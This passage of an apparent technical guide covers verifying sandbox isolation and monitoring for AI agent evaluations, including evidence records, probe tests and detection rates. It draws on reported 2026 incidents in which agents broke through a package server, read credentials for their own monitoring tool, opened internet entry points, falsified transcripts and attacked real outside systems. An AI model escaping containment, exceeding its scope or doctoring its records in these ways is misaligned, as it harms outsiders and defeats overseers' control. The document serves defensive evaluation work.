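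This is mostly OpenAI's own account, though the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasises the alerts that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A quicker response would not have corrected the design, though. OpenAI's repairs in early July removed the weaknesses it had found, but the boundary still depended on a large piece of software having no others.

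Applying Anderson's second requirement reveals the weakness. The package server could make connections that its clients could not, so it was part of the security apparatus and should have met the other two requirements, but a general-purpose package server is far too large to analyze completely. Anderson had also warned about connected computers that accept one another's messages on the assumption that the sender is secure. An attacker who controls one of them may then compromise the whole network.

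### Independent controls

OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully robust and that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for prevention, detection and mitigation. Its new design puts two layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster. The design also isolates, restricts or replaces supporting services that could provide a less protected route.

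Another change is meant to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents that had gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems created new internet-facing entry points there. They had reached the side of NIST's division that decides policy, so they could change the boundary instead of breaking through it.

Whether layers fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of defeating each of two layers. If the failures are independent, its chance of defeating both is 0.01%, but if one stolen password opens both layers, the chance is still about 1%. The true figure for a skilled agent is probably somewhere in between, because an agent that can break one layer is more likely than average to be able to break the other.

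Detection can share a weakness with prevention in the same way. During the incident, agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, which Axios reports included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents should not have had access to credentials for the tool that monitored them, although this access does not mean that they disabled it.

In the running example, a second layer could be a firewall on the physical network outside the gateway. It should have its own short list of allowed destinations, a different administrator login and, ideally, different software. The team can then look for a single password, flaw or mistake that would disable both layers. If there is an obvious one, such as the password to a cloud account that manages both, the layers are not independent. The firewall should also be simple, because complicated software gives the agent more to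 attack.

Many teams cannot verify a modern gateway or the software that runs virtual machines, so they cannot meet Anderson's third requirement for either. Adding a second layer does not make them verifiable, but one unknown flaw should then no longer be enough to let the agent out.

### Whether a test needs the internet

Removing the internet connection closes the most paths, but it may make the test less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. An agent that cannot look up a manual or download a common tool may appear less dangerous than it is, and its developer may then release it with weaker safeguards.

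Anthropic allows exceptions to its sealed default, and for those it works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model leaves its declared scope. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where the burden of proof lies. When AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet in a test, the model took unauthorised actions there, which shows how hard that burden is to meet.

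Irregular's argument has merit, but it does not justify the accidental connection in the company's own incidents. Irregular also gives no figure for how much a sealed test understates a model's ability.

Internet access also changes the objective from "nothing leaves the machine" to something like "the agent takes no action against a system outside the declared scope". It is easy to make a gateway block every outside address, but much harder to make it distinguish requests that read a permitted website from requests that attack it. The evaluation must then rely more on monitors and stop mechanisms, which may act only after some harm has occurred.

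Isolation can make a task impossible when the task depends on something outside the environment. In one of the May training runs, OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent a task that needed files from Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent then tried to break through the package server. In the evaluation behind the July breach, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A team that seals an environment should therefore check that the agent can still complete the task inside it, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

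A stored copy of selected web pages is a compromise. OpenAI now permits its high-risk workloads to use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. The service must return stored pages, because one that forwards requests to live websites is another permitted service on the boundary, with the same weakness as the package server. In May, agents with access to OpenAI's earlier web cache used exposed logins to create a repository on the live Hugging Face site.

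Irregular said in August that it would address standards for internet access in a whitepaper. Meanwhile, a team can measure how much isolation affects scores in its own tests. The team could run the full evaluation in a sealed environment with stored copies of the manuals and tools the task needs. It could then repeat a small sample with live access, under a separate declaration and with an operator watching every run. If the scores are similar, the team has little reason to open the network for the rest.

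## Choosing who produces the evidence

The gateway's declaration lists a single evidence producer, a traffic recorder on the outer side of the gateway. The recorder can prove that data got out, but it is much worse at proving that the gateway stopped anything, because it records nothing whether the gateway blocked a connection or nobody attempted one.

### What a record must establish

Before a team counts a block as evidence, its records have to establish four things:

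- A program in the virtual machine made the attempt.
- The attempt reached the enforcement point.
- The enforcement point refused it.
- The record is complete, with no attempt or outcome missing.

If the outer recorder's log contains no forbidden connection, the gateway may have blocked one, the machine's network link may have been down so that nothing reached the gateway, the agent may never have tried, or the recorder may have stopped working. The last possibility is a practical concern. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that when 29 members of the US Congress questioned OpenAI in August, they cited a Reuters report of earlier tests that ran with monitoring systems disconnected.

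To tell the four cases apart, the team adds a second recorder between the virtual machine and the gateway, keeps the gateway's own log, and makes one permitted API call during the test.

| What happened | Recorder before the gateway | Gateway's log | Recorder after the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Attempt and API call | Attempt refused, API call allowed | API call only |
| Outage on the machine's link | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
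| No attempt | API call only | API call allowed | API call only |
| Dead outer recorder | Attempt and API call | API call allowed, attempt refused or allowed | Nothing |

The last column shows no forbidden connections in any row. Even with the API call, the outer record doesn't show whether a connection was blocked or never attempted, or whether there was an outage or the recorder itself failed. Reading the three records together makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

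Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, a method for checking whether an agent evaluation's records support its reported results, define this kind of sufficiency exactly. Let τ be everything that happened in a run, c(τ) the truth of a claim about it, and φ_E(τ) the records that a set of evidence E retains. The evidence is sufficient for the claim when, for every pair of possible runs,

φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

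Records are sufficient for a claim if, whenever two runs leave the same records, the claim is either true of both or false of both. A run in which the gateway blocks an attempt and a run with no attempt leave the same outer recording, but the gateway refused something only in the first, so that recording is insufficient to show a refusal. If the recording is complete, it is sufficient for the weaker claim that nothing forbidden passed through the gateway during the run.

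### Sending and arrival

A record that something was sent does not prove that it arrived. In one task from *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work, an agent books a clinic appointment whose location changes after the agent has looked it up. If the agent uses the old location, the testers need to know whether it received the information they meant to show it. EnvOS therefore logs when the application serves a page separately from when the model receives it, and takes neither as proof that the model understood the page. If that information never reached the model, the run is invalid and does not count as the agent's failure. If a pre-evaluation check cannot run, it returns "monitor error" and the environment stays out of use.

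The running example has similar gaps. A script may report that it sent a probe even though the packet never left the virtual machine, so the team needs the recorder before the gateway to check. The alert rule can also fire without the message reaching the operator, so the monitor's declaration uses the operator's alert log. That log shows only that the message arrived. To show that the operator saw it, the team would also need an acknowledgement from the operator.

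Keeping separate records helps only if something checks them. Kadu and colleagues deliberately corrupted stored records to test their own checks. In a set of 18 corrupted clinic records, the checks as implemented let three through, two of which concerned delivery. Another model designed 26 corruptions from the written rules alone, and the checks caught 24 and accepted none as clean. A third model designed the cases for the last test and also wrote the program that generated them. There, the checks caught 25 of 39 corruptions, accepted 12 as clean and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 valid records. Simple log checks caught only 4 of the 39. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected answers in this test, so its rates are uncertain, but it is the closest of the three to a test by outsiders.

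### Comparing the producers

| Producer | What it can record | Independence from the agent | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Its stated reasons and actions | None | Anything it omits or gets wrong |
| Transcript | Commands the agent issued and the output it received | Partial, since the agent supplies much of the text | Programs left running in the background, and traffic that produces no output |
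| Host (the computer that runs the virtual machine) | Traffic leaving the machine, starts and stops | Good, unless the agent breaks out of the machine | What happens to the traffic further on |
| Gateway | Which connections it allowed or refused | Good, if the agent has no login to it | Traffic on other routes, and its own faults |
| Receiving server | Data that arrived there | Very good, if it is outside the test environment | Data sent elsewhere, and attempts that never arrived |
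| Human reviewer | Connections between the other records | Depends on what the reviewer reads | Fatigue, volume, and anything the records omit |

The tested system should never be the only source of evidence about its own behaviour. In the validation, that system is the control, rather than the agent tested in the evaluation. A faulty gateway could log a refusal and forward the packet anyway, so the team has to compare the gateway's log with the outer recorder's data. The gateway's declaration should list three producers: the recorder before the gateway for the attempt and its arrival, the gateway's log for the refusal, and the outer recorder for anything that got out.

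Transcripts are convenient because testers already have them. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common interface through which an agent exposes its output, its tool calls and background information for auditors. Testers could then run the same checks on agents built with different software, but the evidence would still come from the agent being tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face breach, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

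A receiving server's records are good evidence only if somebody looks at them, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its incidents had noticed nothing. A tester who needs this evidence should run the receiving server rather than rely on one run by someone else.

People also overrule good evidence. Anthropic found cases of human reviewers dismissing automated warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Reviewers should have to write down why they dismissed a warning, so someone else can check the reason against the original record.

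### Evidence beyond the transcript

After Anthropic's July disclosure, 22 members of Congress wrote to the company on 10 August about its claim that its models had believed the internet was simulated (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The claim seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning, although Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether Anthropic had run any analysis that did not depend on transcripts, such as examining the models' internal activity or repeating the runs under altered conditions, and, if not, why transcripts were strong enough evidence.

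Casar (2026) wrote again on 2 September, this time alone, and called Anthropic's reply insufficient. Mythos 5 had correctly concluded that publishing the package would be a real attack, then reasoned its way out of that conclusion. Casar argued that the question about other evidence had been a request to rule out exactly this possibility. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

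These requests concern two kinds of claim, one about network traffic and the other about the model's beliefs. To validate a blocked network, the team needs the network logs, which can establish that a machine contacted an outside server. The logs cannot establish what the model believed at the time, but the team does not need to know that for this test. Examining the model's internal activity may provide some evidence of its beliefs, but it cannot establish whether a packet left the machine.

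A week after the second letter, Anthropic published its retraction, along with results from repeated runs and from analysis of the models' internal activity. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answers. The analysis of internal activity gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The findings justify Casar's doubt about relying on what a model says, but they do not establish what Mythos 5 believed.

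### Making gaps visible

A log can be accurate in every line and still omit the line that matters. Six measures make omissions and substitutions easier to detect:

- A run identifier in every record ties it to one run. Without it, refusals from yesterday's test could pass for today's.
- A producer identity, preferably backed by a digital signature, shows which component wrote the record. The agent must have no access to the signing key.
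- Sequence numbers expose lost records. The producer has to assign each number when the event occurs, because a collector that numbers records on arrival would number the survivors consecutively and hide the loss.
- Heartbeats, short messages sent at fixed intervals, distinguish a quiet producer from a dead one. If each heartbeat includes the latest sequence number, it also exposes records missing from the end of a log.
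- Synchronised clocks let the team match records from different machines. If the operator's clock runs 20 seconds behind the recorder's, an alert that took 70 seconds appears to have taken 50, and the monitor seems to meet its 60-second limit.
- Storage that the agent cannot write to protects records after they arrive.

The last measure corresponds to control AU-9 in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. *Heimdall* (Chandrasekar and Actis, 2026) summarises AU-9 as protecting audit information from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Preventing unauthorised access matters because an agent that can read the logs can learn what the recorders miss.

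Suppose the gateway numbers each decision it makes, and the collector receives these records:

| Number | Time | Gateway's record |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | 14:03:02 | API call allowed |
| 413 | 14:03:05 | Probe 6 refused |
| 417 | 14:03:12 | API call allowed |
| 418 | 14:03:15 | Probe 8 refused |

The record numbers show that records 414, 415 and 416 are missing from the gateway's log. Without the numbers, the gateway would appear to have been working normally, with nothing to log for seven seconds. The recorder before the gateway shows three events in that interval, two API calls and probe 7, while the outer recorder shows only the two API calls. Probe 7 therefore reached the gateway and did not come out, but no record shows that the gateway refused it. The fault that destroyed the records could also have dropped the packet. The team cannot count probe 7 as a demonstrated block, which points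 towards an inconclusive result, and it should find out why the records disappeared before it sends the probe again.

Sequence numbers and heartbeats cannot expose all missing evidence. If the gateway fails to detect an event, it assigns no number, so the sequence has no gap. A recorder attached to the wrong cable can send heartbeats all day without capturing any of the agent's traffic, so the team must also check that the permitted API call appears in the recorder's log.

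Chandrasekar and Actis, writing for the security company Straiker, describe a commercial sandbox that combines most of these measures. They say the collector sits outside the virtual machine and keeps a list of the producers it expects, and that a missing heartbeat stops the run and pages a responder. The machine that runs the agent cannot declare its own controls healthy. Straiker says it tests the design by interrupting sensors and by omitting or reordering records. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the post gives no test results.

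Stopping a run whenever a heartbeat goes missing can also waste work. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so one brief network fault could waste a day. A team could wait for several missed heartbeats before stopping, but an agent could work unobserved for as long as the team waits.

### Testing whether the records suffice

Zhu and Chang tested their method on a simulated marketplace in which AI agents negotiate sales. They took 1,392 records from earlier experiments and asked which of 12 claims the records could settle, such as how much a buyer gained or whether two groups in an experiment differed only in the intended way. The transcript and final outcome settled none of the 12. They omit, for example, the private value a buyer placed on the goods, which is needed to recompute the buyer's gain. Detailed records of individual sales settled six claims,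 and the full set of records settled all 12. Zhu and Chang designed the record format around those claims, which makes the last result less impressive.

Their test for missing records is more useful here. Before running 30 new negotiations, they signed a list of them and had an outside service timestamp it. Each finished negotiation produced a signed record linked to the previous one, so that later changes would be detectable. They then withheld the last record. The remaining 29 still formed a valid chain, so only the comparison with the list revealed the loss. The verifier reported that it could not confirm the set was complete.

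The list of probes attached to the gateway's declaration can serve the same purpose if the team stores it outside the test environment before sending the first probe. A list of every run started would likewise have helped Anthropic, whose first search missed a set of transcripts. But no list can cover what an agent will attempt on its own initiative, so the team has to rely on sequence numbers, heartbeats and a second recorder for those attempts.

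The method gave the expected result for all 11 designed faults and raised no false alarm on eight harmless variations. But it cannot detect an event that someone kept from reaching the recorder, or a list that was misleading from the start. One operator also held all the signing keys in the test, so the separation between roles was technical and not organisational. When Zhu and Chang asked a language model to predict the verifier's verdicts from the written rules, it matched only 3 of 11. That was one model in an exploratory test, but a team can try something similar by giving a colleague its declaration and some sample records and asking them to predict the verdict.

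### Cost and privacy

Producing the records can take little time and storage. In Zhu and Chang's test, it added 0.021% to the time the model spent generating text and used 9.9 kilobytes per negotiation. At that size, one record for each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would total about 1.4 gigabytes. A full recording of network traffic would be far larger, since a single run can generate many connections.

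Review is likely to cost more. METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, including experiments. It still had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data omitted a small part of the activity. A sealed environment makes the first pass easier because a simple program can search the outer recording for any destination other than the API. People can then focus on the exceptions and on gaps in the records.

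More detailed records also create a privacy problem. A complete traffic recording of the Opus 4.7 runs could have preserved another copy of the production data the model extracted. In July Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript but withheld the others for now to protect the affected organisations. Casar objected that, without the logs, nobody outside the company could test its assurances. Both concerns are reasonable, and giving an independent investigator access, as Anthropic has agreed to do with METR, partly addresses both.

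ClaimReceipt splits each record into a public part and an encrypted part that only an auditor can open. When Zhu and Chang withheld the encrypted parts, the public parts were still enough to confirm that no negotiation was missing, but not to verify the economic results. The public part contains a digital fingerprint of the private data, computed with a secret random number. The secret number prevents an outsider from discovering a price by computing the fingerprint of every plausible price and looking for a match.

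Testing the gateway requires less data. Its objective does not cover the content of API calls, so destinations, times, sizes and probe identifiers are enough. The team can leave that content out of the network log and set a date for deleting whatever else it keeps.

### When two producers share a fault

Agreement between two producers of evidence is weak confirmation if the same error can affect both. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitors would have agreed with the transcript only because they took the same mistake from it. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when shown each command's output without the preceding context. This suggests that reviewers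 should look at actions and network records before they read the agent's explanation.

A separately written program is a weaker check than it seems if it relies on the same data as the original. In EnvOS, a second scoring program matched the original on all 51 counted runs of the clinic task, except for a calendar check that it did not reconstruct. The same team wrote both programs, and both read the same archive. Comparing their results could expose a programming error in one of them, but not a mistake in the archive.

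In the running example, both traffic recorders might use software that ignores IPv6, or save to the same full disk. The team can look for such faults by listing each producer's software, login, clock, storage and network connection, and checking for anything that appears twice. It can also read the byte counter on the gateway's outer network port, which counts traffic of every protocol. If the counter shows more data than the outer recorder captured, the recorder missed some traffic.

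## Testing a control that blocks

A forbidden request that gets no answer proves very little by itself. The gateway may have refused it, but the destination server may also have been down, or the virtual machine may have had no working network. A test of a blocking control therefore has to show that the request would have got out without the block.

### Three linked probes

The target is a small web server that the testers own, with nothing valuable on it. It sits outside the gateway, at an address that is not on the allowlist, and answers each request with a new one-time code, so nobody can mistake an old reply or an error page for a fresh one. The virtual machine contains no agent during the test. The testers send three probes:

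1. **A permitted request.** They call the model's API through the gateway. The call must succeed, which shows that the machine's network, the gateway and the recorders are working.
2. **A forbidden request.** From the same machine and account, they ask the test server for a page. The request must fail, and it must fail at the gateway: the recorder in front of the gateway shows the attempt, the gateway's log shows the refusal, and the test server has received nothing.
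3. **The same forbidden request with the block lifted.** A supervisor adds a temporary rule to the gateway that admits the test server and nothing else. The request must now succeed.

The supervisor then removes the temporary rule, and the testers send the forbidden request again to confirm that the block is back. The agent enters the machine only after this check.

If only the rule changed between the second and third probes, the rule must explain the difference in their results. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, recommends the same comparison for controls in general, and notes that it shows cause only if the two tests differ in nothing but the control. An engineer who lifts the block by restarting the gateway in maintenance mode changes much more than one rule. The pass criterion in the gateway's declaration mentions only the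 first two probes, so the team should issue a new version that includes the third.

Some teams already run the first two. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under the kinds of security restrictions that companies impose. Before each run, direct probes check that every restriction blocks what it should, adversarial probes try to bypass the restrictions, and enablement probes check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the testers treat the failure as an infrastructure error and replace the sandbox, so the fault never counts against the agent.

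The third probe catches a forbidden request that would have failed even without the control. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on the agent framework OpenParallax, describes a start-up check that could have this problem. In the check, the agent's process attempts several things that the sandbox should prevent. According to the project's documentation, *Canary Probe Verification*, one of the Linux probes tries to read the system's password file. Linux normally lets only administrators read that file, so under an ordinary account the probe would fail with or without a sandbox. Repeating the probe with the sandbox off would reveal the problem.

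### Reading the results

| Permitted request | Forbidden request, block in place | Same request, block lifted | What the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails, and the gateway logs a refusal | Succeeds | The gateway blocks this request on this route. |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Not needed | The route is open and the block has failed. |
| Succeeds | Times out, with no refusal in the log | Times out | Probably an outage at the test server or on the way to it. This looks like a block but says nothing about the gateway. |
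| Succeeds | Times out, with no refusal in the log | Succeeds | The rule makes a difference, but no record shows the refusal. The gateway may drop traffic without logging it. |
| Succeeds | Fails, and the gateway logs a refusal | Fails | The gateway refused the request, but something else may also have stopped it, such as a second firewall or a fault at the test server. |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The machine's network or the gateway is down, so the test says nothing about the block. |

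Without the third probe, an outage at the test server would look the same as a gateway that silently drops traffic. Security scan results can be ambiguous in the same way. The tool described in Rapid7's manual *Segmentation and Firewall Testing MetaModule* checks which network ports let traffic out, and labels a port "filtered" when the outside server sends no response. The manual says this typically means a firewall blocked the traffic, but a crashed server would also send no response.

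An explicit refusal is clearer than silence, but it can mislead in the opposite direction. Rapid7 labels a port "closed" when traffic gets through but no program is listening at the other end. The sender may then see a refused connection, just as it would if a firewall had rejected the traffic. A tester who checks only the error message inside the virtual machine could therefore record an open path as a block. The gateway's log and the traffic recorded on the test server show whether the traffic got through.

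*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) shows how many things can go wrong between sending a probe and getting its result. The researchers ran 94 commands that their policy should have denied through a real sandbox, and looked for a genuine denial marker instead of counting every error as a refusal. They first had to fix four faults in how their test delivered the commands. Of the 66 commands on which the sandbox could be judged, five took effect, and one of those was a genuine escape.

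If the running example has a second firewall outside the gateway, the best place for the test server is between the two. Lifting the gateway's block then makes the test server reachable while the internet stays blocked. The second firewall needs its own three probes, with the test server moved outside it.

### Choosing and sending the probes

Each route the team found when tracing the system needs its own probes. A web request over IPv4, for example, doesn't test whether IPv6 is blocked. For name lookups, the testers need a domain whose name server they run, so they can see any lookup that gets out. Chandrasekar and Actis also list redirects, caches and any service that fetches pages on the agent's behalf. Davidovich and colleagues' adversarial probes include connecting to a numerical address instead of a name, using an unusual port, and starting a second program to see whether it inherits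 the restrictions.

Similar actions can also need separate probes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes an earlier simulation based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing a file will also block deleting one. The real sandbox did not behave that way.

The result of a probe can also depend on the account that sends it. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments in which agents rebuild existing software, checks its boundaries under the agent's own account before each run. On its Ubuntu machines the network filter applies only to that account, so a probe from an administrator's account would not test the filter. The gateway's declaration assumes an agent with administrator rights, so the testers should send the probes with those rights.

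Testers should keep the agent out of the test for two reasons. First, nobody should open a network, even briefly, while a capable attacker is connected to it. Second, an agent that has already worked in the machine may have changed the tools that the test uses. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a sandbox in which agents have administrator rights and could replace ordinary commands with versions that hide their changes. Checking the commands against stored fingerprints would not help, because the program that computes the fingerprints is in the same sandbox. The testers should probe a fresh machine and remove every trace of the probes before the agent starts, since a leftover script with the test server's address would give the agent a destination to try.

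Timing also affects the result. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software systems, requires time-dependent conditions to hold over a period, because a single check could happen while the system is in a temporary state. The gateway's objective applies as soon as the virtual machine starts, so the testers should repeat the forbidden request from the first seconds of start-up and again while the gateway restarts.

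### The watched failure

When the third probe succeeds, the team knows that the forbidden request can get out, but not yet whether its test would report this. Usually a recorder captures the request, a script reads the recording, a rule compares it with the criteria, and a message goes to whoever decides whether the evaluation may start. A fault in any of these steps could produce a pass even though the network is open.

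In a watched failure, a supervisor deliberately breaks the control and the team runs its complete test exactly as it would before an evaluation. The team must see the test return "fail". In the running example, the supervisor adds the temporary rule and starts the normal pre-run check with an empty job in place of the agent. The test server receives the request, the outer recorder captures it, the check returns "fail", and the software that launches evaluations does not start the job. If the check returns "pass", the team has to question every earlier pass from the same check.

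Testing the whole chain goes further than a positive control, which shows that the probe can detect an open path. Suppose the request reaches the test server and the recorder captures it, but the script that produces the verdict is still reading yesterday's recording. The positive control has worked, yet the script reports "pass" even though the probe got out. Only a test of the whole chain would reveal the mistake. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026), on safety checks that stop working when the software around them changes, makes a similar distinction. For a filter that searches a model's output for a forbidden pattern, it distinguishes between checking whether the filter found the pattern and checking whether finding it blocked the output.

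It would be useful to watch OpenParallax's sandbox fail. Its check can skip the network probe on older versions of Linux and still report "verified: true", because skipped probes do not count against the result. When that happens, opening the network on purpose would not change the result. According to *Parallax*, the system refuses to start after a failed check, but the sample code in the documentation only logs a warning. Breaking the sandbox once would show which a given installation does.

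The team should also rehearse the break, with the supervisor following the same steps but saving the gateway's rules unchanged. The test must still report "pass". Without this check, a "fail" after the real break might come from the gateway reloading its rules, and would not show that the test can detect a missing block.

### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have long watched a test fail before trusting it. They were calling this practice "Test First" by 1998, according to 8th Light's *Test first* (2013), and Kent Beck, who originated it, later renamed it test-driven development. The programmer writes a test for a feature that does not exist yet, runs it, and writes the feature only after seeing the test fail, because a test that passes before the feature exists cannot be testing that feature. Leanpub's *Statement-first programming* stresses that writing the test first is not enough,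 and that the programmer must also run it and see it fail.

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, applies the idea to finished programs. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as deleting a line, and runs the tests to see whether any of them fail. Hill (2026) used it in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* on his own program, which checks the evidence behind claims about AI agents. The program contained 112 statements that could reject bad evidence. Hill deleted them one at a time, and in 75 cases every test still passed. He then repaired four known weaknesses and added a test for each, but the tests still caught only 37 of the original 112 deletions. They caught more when he added tests aimed at the individual statements.

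Hill measured only his own software, so his percentages may not hold elsewhere. But he also cites a report from hardware verification at IBM, where typically 20% of the formulas in a first round were trivially true, and these always pointed to a real problem. Hill's conclusion that "a gate that has never been observed failing has not been observed working" applies directly to a gateway.

Hill also records false results from his own tools. One test reported that the program had rejected all 16 forged files, but the program had never started, and the test had counted the start-up error as a rejection. When a different error produced the same result months later, he caught it because a valid file had failed too. The permitted request provides the same check on the gateway test. His mutation tool once reported a perfect score because the tests were failing before it deleted anything, so every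 deletion appeared to have been caught.

A team can use this method to check its probe list. With the outer firewall closed, the supervisor disables one gateway rule at a time (IPv4, then IPv6, then name lookups) and reruns the test. If the verdict is still "pass" with the IPv6 rule disabled, no probe covers IPv6.

Fault injection, the third practice behind the watched failure, causes a fault in a running system to see how the rest of it responds. Tian et al. (2026), in *EAST*, injected faults into 1,600 simulated runs of AI systems that control physical machines, and 699 of the runs broke at least one safety requirement. They also ran 1,600 cases in which the injection changed nothing, and none produced a false safety report. The rehearsal with unchanged gateway rules serves the same purpose as those cases, on a much smaller scale.

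### Why uneventful runs are weak evidence

A team might argue that thousands of runs without an incident already show that the network is closed. The figures from Anthropic's July review suggest otherwise. It found attacks on real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If each run independently has probability *p* of producing such an attack, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

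1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 6/141,006, this reaches 95% only when *n* is about 70,000. A trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of producing an attack, so a team that relied on it would probably see nothing wrong.

By Srivastava's figures, it takes 2,995 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 299 to show that it is below 1 in 100. These bounds hold only if the runs are independent and resemble future runs, which may not be the case with a new model or a harder task.

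Not all of the reviewed runs behind the rate of 1 in 23,500 shared the faulty environment. Claude could have obtained internet access in all of them, but Anthropic does not say how many had the open connection. If only 1% did, the rate in the faulty environment would be about 1 in 235, and 700 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing an attack. The runs also may not have been independent, since four of the six involved the same scenario. In addition, the first search missed the January incident. The rate of 1 in 23,500 therefore illustrates how rare the visible incidents were among the reviewed runs, but does not estimate how often an open connection leads to an attack.

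Whatever the true rate, waiting for an incident is a poor way to find an open path, because an incident occurs only if the path is open and the agent finds it and then attacks something outside. A direct probe takes seconds and only needs the path to be open.

### Anthropic's checks before an evaluation

Anthropic's August practices for outside testers call for verifying the seal before every evaluation but don't specify how. The three probes are one way to do it.

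The model itself should then look for weaknesses. It first analyses the sandbox's configuration without running anything, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, to contain any escape from the first. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends doing this at length beforehand.

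This is consistent with the rule that no agent should be present during the three probes. The testers run the probes first, in an empty machine, and lift the block only during the probes. They add the model after restoring the block. They can leave a harmless server between the two sandboxes and count any contact with it as an escape. After the test, they should delete the machine, because the model may have altered it.

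A model may try escape routes that nobody listed, so it is a useful addition to fixed probes. A failed escape is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or time, or a later model may succeed. The exercise also helps only in the environments where it is run. Anthropic had been using its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but it admits that the wider effort left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. When it later reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

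Anthropic's last check is whether the task is solvable in principle. To check this for 89 tasks, Davidovich and colleagues ran each official solution under their strictest restrictions, and 50 still worked. They wrote new solutions that complied for another 32. The remaining seven could not be completed by any permitted means. Six required the agent to write to a protected part of the system, and one needed a file from Hugging Face, which the network rules blocked.

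In a security evaluation, the equivalent is to have a person or a script capture the flag inside the sealed environment. This test can reveal an unreachable target, but it would not have caught the problem in the January incident, because the model cut off the target during the run. Cases like that require a way for the agent to give up, tested beforehand.

### What probes cannot show

A probe tests only a route that somebody thought of. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service, which probes of direct traffic would have missed. Even an ordinary request to that service would not have revealed its unknown flaw.

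Watching a test fail has the same limit. Hill improved his tests until deleting any statement he could usefully test made at least one of them fail. The program still accepted a set of evidence in which one file was a link to something outside the set. It had no rule against such links, so there was nothing to delete. Similarly, disabling the gateway's rules one by one shows whether the test covers each rule, but it cannot reveal a route that no rule covers.

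More probes narrow this gap but do not close it, and their results describe the gateway only as it was during the test. The team should therefore publish the routes it tried and those it knows it did not try. *RecreationWorld* does this for its Android environment, which relies on offline software and the removal of credentials. The paper acknowledges that it does not yet verify a filter on network traffic for that environment.

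## Testing a control that detects

If the agent finds a route that no probe covered, the monitor may be the only control that detects it. How reassuring the absence of alerts is depends on the monitor's detection rate.

### What silence is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 runs contain a breach and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. Before checking the monitor, the team puts the chance of a breach in any given run at 10%. With a detection rate of 95%, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 runs with a breach. It raises no alarm in the other five or in the 900 clean runs, so a run without an alarm has a 5 in 905 chance, or 0.55%, of containing a breach.

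Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *p* is the chance of a breach before anyone looks at the monitor and *d* is the detection rate,

P(breach | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If the team initially puts the chance of a breach at 10% and the control raises no alert, the estimate falls to 5.3% with a detection rate of 50% but stays at 10% with a detection rate of zero.

Nobody knows *d* for an untested monitor, so the true figure could be anywhere up to 10%. If a team assumes that its monitor catches half of all breaches, the resulting 5.3% depends on that untested assumption. Srivastava applies a similar rule to routes that no monitor covers, where the absence of a signal leaves the claim "Unresolved" and never counts as evidence of safety.

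### The AISI incident

In July 2026 AISI learned from a monitor not built to watch evaluations that its test agents were attacking real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for attack exercises) with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse.

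In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

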